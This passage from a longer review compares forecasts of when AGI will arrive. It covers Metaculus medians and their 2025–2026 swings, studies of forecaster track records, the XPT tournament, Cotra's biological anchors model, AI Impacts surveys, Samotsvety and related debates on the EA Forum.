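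In the older study, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021), Charles Dillon, a volunteer at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, looked for a bias towards early or late dates. Dillon collected 259 AI questions and took the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer could become obvious.

Of 41 questions that asked for a date, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. These seven are misleading as evidence that AI was moving faster than people expected, because when most questions run for many years, the first to resolve are bound to be those where the event came early. Dillon therefore also checked the unresolved questions. Forecasters had given five of the 41 events at least a 75% chance of having happened by then, and only two had, although a third arguably should have counted. By this measure, forecasters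 had expected progress slightly too soon.

On the 41 relevant yes/no questions, forecasters expected about 17 of the events to happen, and 11 did. If their probabilities had been right and the events independent, there would have been a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer happening. But AI developments tend to speed up or slow down together, which makes such a miss more likely. On 16 numerical questions, progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight, and 14 of the answers fell outside the middle half of the forecast. Dillon concluded that there was weak evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon and were particularly overconfident on numerical questions.

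Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found a more mixed pattern in 69 resolved questions. Forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto thought this fit a picture of AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider effects lagged, but doubted that some of the non-benchmark measures had much to do with AI progress.

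None of these studies could test a forecast of AGI in 2033. Dillon's yes/no questions all ran for less than a year, with a median of 77 days. Someone can forecast next quarter's benchmark score by extending a trend, but a date ten years away depends on whether the trend lasts and whether AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet. The studies give a reason to take Metaculus users seriously about the near future of AI, but they don't show whether the AGI medians are more likely to be too early or too late.

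### The rise in 2025

The strong median was July 2031 at the start of 2025. By February it had fallen to April 2030, after OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. By October it had risen to June 2033, and by late January 2026 to November 2033.

In February, the forecast gave a 50% chance of a qualifying system by April 2030. The October quartiles, October 2028 and June 2033, imply that this probability had fallen to about 33%. The eight months that passed without AGI can explain only a small part of that drop.

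Wiblin (2026) offered an explanation for the change in timelines in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Developers had trained reasoning models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier work. During 2025 the models became much better at mathematics but not at booking a flight or organising an event. More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving them longer to think, which would be too expensive to repeat on the same scale. Wiblin was not confident in this reasoning, because AI companies had so far always found something else to scale up.

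### How writers used the 2025 medians

In *Forecasting AGI* (February 2025), Ånestrand compared the strong AGI median on Metaculus with other public forecasts. Manifold traders gave a 47% chance of AGI before 2028, more than two years ahead of the Metaculus median. Manifold's question covered only intellectual tasks, and Ånestrand thought it was closer to a real definition of AGI because an AI could transform the world without a robot body. Ånestrand thought the model car was probably the hardest of the Metaculus question's tests and, for much the same reasons as earlier critics, considered that question only a rough proxy.

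Metaculus users also seem to have expected something other than conversation to delay the strong question's resolution. In October 2025, the Metaculus median for the first AI to pass the harder Turing test that Barnett had proposed was May 2029, four years before the median for the strong question.

The figure had more influence on a decision by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) announced on 20 March that the organisation would concentrate on AGI because AGI by 2030 was plausible, and cited the Metaculus forecast as part of the evidence. A commenter praised the organisation for acting on its beliefs but strongly objected to this citation, pointing out that the forecast's tests were short and that none of them measured whether a machine could learn a new task as quickly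 as a person. The commenter accepted that any AI that passed might be within a year or two of replacing most office workers, but considered that a large assumption.

80,000 Hours conceded in its reply that the question was a mediocre proxy, included mainly to show how much its own and other people's timelines had shortened. Internally it used a different definition, an AI that matches at least half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The critic found this reassuring, but if the evidence is the change in the median, then it matters how much of that change was a composition effect, and later rises count too. The median was close to its low point when the post appeared, and it rose by about three years over the next seven months.

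David Mathers had made a similar objection to the criteria under Leong's 2023 post. Another EA Forum user made the opposite objection when the medians were about 2027 and 2032, arguing that those dates were far too early for the criteria as written because of the Turing test and the limit on SAT exams in the training data.

### Did anyone cite the rises?

Writers did cite the 2025 rise, though often for a different purpose. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (2025), a sceptical EA Forum post, treated the move from 2030 to 2033 as a sign that believers in imminent AGI were postponing their prediction instead of reconsidering it. A footnote calculated that if the date kept slipping by three years per year, the forecast in 2033 would be 2057. This extrapolation is Gabe M's in the opposite direction and fails for the same reason. Another footnote acknowledged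 that it was ridiculous.

Wiblin, who expected AGI fairly early, also reported the 2025 rise in full. But Forethought's *Broad Timelines* supported its claim that everyone was shortening their timelines with an 80,000 Hours graph in which the expected wait on Metaculus shrinks from about 50 years to about five. The five-year figure was accurate for February 2025, but not for the months after the rise. The much larger rise of 2021 appears in these debates mostly as an aside in comments on the fall that followed.

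Readers who hear mainly about the falls get an exaggerated impression of how far the forecast moved. On the weak question, the median fell by 18 years in 2020, rose by 15 by October 2021, and then fell by 15 by April 2022. The falls add up to 33 years, but the net change was only 18.

The 2025 rise didn't last either. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) called the earlier episode perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". While Wiblin was finishing that episode, programmers were discovering that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could carry out substantial software projects on its own. Nobody had visibly solved the problems that were expected to hold AI back, such as its inability to keep learning on the job. Longer thinking time had also mattered less than people believed, which undercut one of the main reasons for the rise.

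### Why the weak question was still open in 2026

By October 2026, according to Metaculus, the strong median had fallen back to 8 November 2030. The weak median was 3 September 2027, only six weeks earlier than it had been a year before. The "little over two years" that Leong had reported for weak AGI had run out in mid-2025. Missing a date that had a 50% chance is a small error, but the lack of a qualifying system needs some explanation, because AI had become very good at harder tasks. By mid-2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, while the weak question still required a good score on a school mathematics exam.

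Part of the answer is that people had counted passes by different systems. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the AI commentator Ethan Mollick judged in February that AI had passed three of the four tests, with GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. That left only Montezuma's Revenge. But the criteria require a single system to pass all four tests, and Mollick's count combined three systems. The SAT result also counts only if the training data contained fewer than ten SAT exams.

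The Turing test has no obvious judge. Metaculus' question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "ambiguous" in March 2025, so forecasters could not just wait for the contest to award its medal. Commercial chatbots could still be identified as machines because they refused certain requests.

The Atari game was probably within AI's reach. In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) was April 2026 for an AI that could learn the game in under half an hour, and the weak question allows almost 100 hours. But nobody had a reason to train a single system for all four tests and publish the result. In an EA Forum exchange about adapting GPT-5 for the purpose, one participant who took the Metaculus forecasts seriously agreed that it already seemed possible, but said that nobody appeared to be doing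 it. Dillon had seen the same problem in 2021, when forecasters were sometimes wrong because nobody had attempted the task or submitted the result in the required form.

The October 2026 forecast on the weak question had a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Taken literally, this gave more than a one-in-four chance that someone had already announced a qualifying system and Metaculus had not yet recognised it. Forecasters may have suspected this, but some of that probability may have come from forecasts that users had not updated since the summer.

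## How the medians compared with other forecasts

Forum authors could also find AGI dates in other sources, most of which gave later dates than Metaculus. On 31 October 2022, the Metaculus median was 2028 on the weak question and 2040 on the strong one. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compared these figures with the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which closed that day. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with top records in tournaments on short-run questions) and 89 experts debated and made forecasts for four months.

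Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a forecasting model in 2020 and revised its conclusion in 2022. The research project AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) reported the forecast of Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong records. The survey medians in the table come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* for 2016, a review by the research organisation Epoch AI for 2022, and Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) for 2023.

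| Source | Date of forecast | People asked | Event | Median or probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Machines do all tasks, or all occupations, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 (tasks), 2138 (occupations) |
| Cotra's report | 2020 | One researcher, using a model | Transformative AI | About 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey | Summer 2022 | 738 AI researchers | All tasks, as in 2016 | 2059 |
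| Cotra's update | August 2022 | One researcher | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | About 2040 |
| Metaculus, weak question | 31 October 2022 | Any user | Four short tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, strong question | 31 October 2022 | Any user | Harder tests, including the model car | 2040 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 31 October 2022 | 32 to 34 people | Turing test, expert knowledge, programming and Montezuma's Revenge | 2060 |
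| Tournament, experts | 31 October 2022 | 23 or 24 people | Same as for the superforecasters | 2046 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | 8 members | Adversarial Turing test against a well-informed human | 31% by 2030, median 2041 |
| AI Impacts survey | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | All tasks, or all occupations, as in 2016 | 2047 (tasks), 2116 (occupations) |

The forecasts in the table are about different events, were made at different times and use different kinds of median, so sorting them by the last column would not show who expected AGI soonest. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the tournament closed but before Samotsvety met. Samotsvety's 2041 is the average of eight people's individual medians, which ranged from 2034 to 2060, while the survey's 2047 was calculated by averaging the researchers' probabilities for each year.

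### Similar tests, different forecasters

The tournament allows the most direct comparison with Metaculus. Its question had the same conversation, knowledge and programming tests as the strong question, but replaced the model car test with Montezuma's Revenge. Hadshar considers it harder than the weak question and easier than the strong one. If so, consistent Metaculus users would have given it a median between 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters' median was 2060, so at least twenty years of the gap would be due to the forecasters rather than the criteria.

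The superforecasters debated in teams, and the spread of their medians shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among the AI specialists grew by 35%. Only nine of the experts who answered the question specialised in AI, though their median was also 2046.

The forecasts still depended heavily on definitions. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of 13% that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace human labour entirely, or would transform the world to the same degree. They gave 3.8% for a year by 2070 in which the world economy grew by more than 15%. Together, the answers imply that AI would probably pass a demanding set of tests by 2060 and still leave most of the economy recognisable. Some of this apparent inconsistency may be due to carelessness, since the same group gave only 3% for such growth by 2100, and it can't be less likely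 by 2100 than by 2070.

### How biological anchors works

Cotra published the *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong in 2020. Its method, biological anchors, treats the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and uses it to estimate how much computation training a comparable AI would take:

1. Estimate how much computation the brain performs.
2. Use biology to estimate the computation needed for training. One anchor is what a brain performs over a human lifetime, which could be as little as 10²⁴ operations. Another is the computation in the whole of evolution, up to 10⁵². Others start from the size of the brain or the genome. Cotra gave each anchor a weight.
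3. Project how quickly algorithms will improve, computing will get cheaper and developers will spend more.
4. Find the year when someone could afford the training run.

Cotra's model gave an 8% chance that this would happen by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Cotra expected the model to be too optimistic about the next few years, when developers might be able to afford a training run but lack the data or testing needed to produce a working system. She expected it to be too pessimistic about the distant future, by which time someone might have found another route. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky accepted most of the criticisms of the method but still thought it useful for setting limits on the date.

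In the 2021 AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra quantified the industrial-revolution standard for transformative AI as the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. A system that passed all the Metaculus tests might still not have that effect, for instance if it cost too much to run, and software could have it without passing a Turing test.

The model's date depended heavily on its inputs. When Hadshar replaced some of them with the superforecasters' estimates, the chance of an affordable training run by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the median moved to about 2080. Later, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, compared Cotra's inputs with what had happened. The forecasts of spending and computing costs were close, but algorithms had improved by 200% a year instead of the 30% Cotra assumed. Over five years, that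 is a 243-fold improvement instead of a fourfold one. Cotra had warned that this input had the least research behind it. Critics of a Metaculus median can't trace an error to its source in this way, because the median doesn't come with a shared set of assumptions.

In August 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved Cotra's median from about 2050 to about 2040. Of the four reasons Alexander counted for the change, about one and a half were that GPT models were more impressive than expected, and another one and a half were corrections to Cotra's forecasting model. The remaining reason was a lower bar for "transformative", so part of the ten-year change came from redefining what was being forecast.

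### What AI researchers said

The AI Impacts surveys had by far the most respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences. But only 17% of the 4,271 researchers invited in 2022 took part, and those who expected AGI soon may have been more likely to reply.

Survey respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when they could do the same for every occupation. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. In 2023 the second date was 69 years later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a 2025 review by Benjamin Todd, suggests that respondents may have been thinking of jobs such as priest, in which people might prefer a human. But they were told to ignore such preferences. Todd's other suggestion, that respondents weren't thinking carefully,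 seems more likely.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. Researchers asked when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave a median answer of 20 years. Others were asked for the probability within a fixed number of years, and their median answer reached 50% only at 40 years.

The all-tasks median hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, while the Metaculus forecasts rose and fell. It moved about 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The steadiness before 2022 was not a sign of accuracy. Alexander checked the surveys' forecasts for narrower milestones and found that nine had arrived earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none later. The respondents expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten a former champion in 2019. ChatGPT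 met five more milestones three months after the survey closed, although respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey, giving equal weight to the questions about tasks and occupations and taking the median of the researchers' probabilities instead of the mean. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of the researchers' probabilities for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski therefore advised against quoting a single year, and had very low confidence that using the median was an improvement.

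Combining the two questions is meant to stop people from choosing the answer they prefer. Of seven academic articles that cited either 2023 result, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. But the combined date, 2073, is a compromise between two contradictory answers, so it is hard to call it what researchers believe.

### Grilo's bet

Vasco Grilo, who had posted Metaculus's track record on the EA Forum in 2023, shared the reanalysis there on 9 January 2025 in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo 2025). Grilo also offered a bet to people with much shorter timelines. Grilo would pay $10,000, adjusted for inflation, if Metaculus's question about superintelligent AI resolved by the end of 2028. Otherwise, the other person would pay Grilo the same amount in January 2029.

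The case for longer timelines was weaker than the title suggested. Adamczewski's count showed selective quotation in academic articles rather than on the forums, and the later date depended on giving half the weight to the occupations question. One reader doubted the researchers' expertise because at least a quarter of them were certain of full automation by 2103, and Grilo agreed that they were overconfident.

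Grilo had approached some prominent people who were worried about AI about the bet, without success. This doesn't show that people did not really believe in short timelines, which Grilo thought was the most likely reason. The question required an AI that could match the best humans at every task, including sport, if necessary by designing robots for it. At even odds, the bet was attractive only to someone who thought this more likely than not by the end of 2028. The Metaculus median for the much easier strong question was 2031 at the time, so anyone who agreed with Metaculus should have declined.

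One commenter objected that winning is worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe, an objection Barnett and Besiroglu had also faced in 2022. Grilo offered a later deadline to compensate. If the other person saw a 60% chance of superintelligence by that deadline, and an 80% chance of being paid if it came, their expected profit would be 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4, or 8% of the stake. The question measures the time from weak AGI to superintelligence, so another commenter feared that disputes over the definition of weak AGI could make it resolve ambiguously. Grilo replied that nobody would pay in that case.

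### Was Samotsvety a better guide?

Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's founders, argued in Samotsvety (2022) for trusting the group over Metaculus. He said that Metaculus rewards shallow forecasts on many questions and that anyone can join. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Joe Carlsmith's long report on the risk of power-seeking AI. Most Samotsvety members had read or at least skimmed the report, and the group had discussed it section by section for several weeks. Lifland also ranked Samotsvety above a group of superforecasters, while admitting to bias.

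But the group's record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year. Eight people are also a small sample, and some had joined through social connections, which tied the group more closely to effective altruism. In September 2022, Lifland tried to check whether these ties affected the forecasts. All eleven participants together gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, and the five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining gave 26%. The difference is modest, but by then the five had been discussing AI with the others.

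A good forecasting record doesn't settle the matter either, because two groups that had excelled at short-run questions disagreed widely. Using almost the same definition of AGI, the superforecasters in the tournament's follow-up survey gave it a 13% chance by 2070, while Samotsvety's September forecast gave it 32% by a date nearly thirty years earlier. Something other than short-run skill must explain the difference, such as how much each group had read about AI or which arguments persuaded them.

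By January 2023, Samotsvety's median had moved to 2041. Yagudin and colleagues attributed the change to more time spent thinking, experience with the latest AI systems and less reliance on historical base rates. But the definition of AGI had also changed, from economic transformation to a Turing test. They asked members to interpret the test "in spirit", which avoided arguments about edge cases but made it less clear what each person was forecasting.

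Epoch AI, which had requested the new forecast for its review, asked eight of its staff to weight each forecast by how likely they thought the forecaster was to be well calibrated on the question. The weights therefore reflect informed opinion and do not measure accuracy. Among the forecasts based on judgment, the average weights were 0.40 for Samotsvety, 0.23 for Metaculus, 0.17 for Cotra's personal forecast, 0.12 for Karnofsky's and 0.08 for the 2022 survey. Individual weights for Metaculus ranged from 0.14 to 0.40. Epoch AI explained that most of its staff knew and trusted the forecasting of both Samotsvety and Metaculus.

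They also made little difference to the combined median of 2045. Samotsvety, Metaculus and Cotra together had 80% of the weight, and Epoch AI put all three of their medians between 2039 and 2043.

### How independent were they?

That agreement is less impressive because the three did not reach their dates separately. Samotsvety had recruited some of its members for their results on Metaculus and adapted its definition of AGI from a Metaculus question. Cotra had published the draft report on LessWrong and asked for comments, and noted in the 2022 update that very short timelines had become much more common there. A commenter on *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence*, the EA Forum version of Epoch AI's review, wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were, and assumed that the Metaculus forecast already took the others into account.

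The similarity of the dates is a reason to suspect that the forecasts were not independent. An economy growing ten times faster, a robot that builds a model car and a machine that passes a Turing test are very different events. If people had worked out each date from its definition, they would probably not have arrived at 2040, 2040 and 2041. A shared feeling that AGI was about twenty years away would explain the similarity better, though it could be a coincidence. As with herding within Metaculus, three forecasts that share their sources should count for less than three independent ones.

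The tournament's superforecasters knew about the Metaculus forecasts too, but some argued that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. In that sense they were more independent of the forums, and most of the surveyed researchers probably were too. That independence doesn't make their later dates more accurate, since it can come from paying little attention to the subject.

Alexander found that none of Metaculus, the surveys and Cotra's model performed well when judged on consistency and nearer-term forecasts. He still advised readers not to correct for whichever bias they suspected, because the forecasters had already considered biases in both directions. He concluded that transformative AI would probably arrive 10 to 40 years after he wrote, but could come earlier or later.

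### Later checks

Todd reached a similar verdict in a 2025 review for 80,000 Hours that compared five groups. He judged the Metaculus definition too strict, because it required robotics, and too loose, because it didn't require long projects or new scientific ideas. Metaculus forecasters also seemed unusually interested in AI. Todd put some weight on every group and concluded that expert opinion could neither rule out AGI before 2030 nor establish that it was coming. The review's summary table lists Metaculus, the tournament and Samotsvety as using the same definition, but only Metaculus required a robot. The table therefore overstates how much of their disagreement was a difference of opinion.

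*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast gave about 2054 as the date when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

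These results count against the superforecasters' late dates, and against discounting the forums simply because they expected AGI early. They are weaker evidence about when AI will replace workers. Most forecasters, including Todd, had correctly expected little effect on total output and employment by then.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a definition much closer to AI replacing workers. It requires AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median member of each group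 gave that an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their overall median falls between those years.

The panel's short-run forecasts already looked too low. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. The median superforecaster expected this to reach 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.
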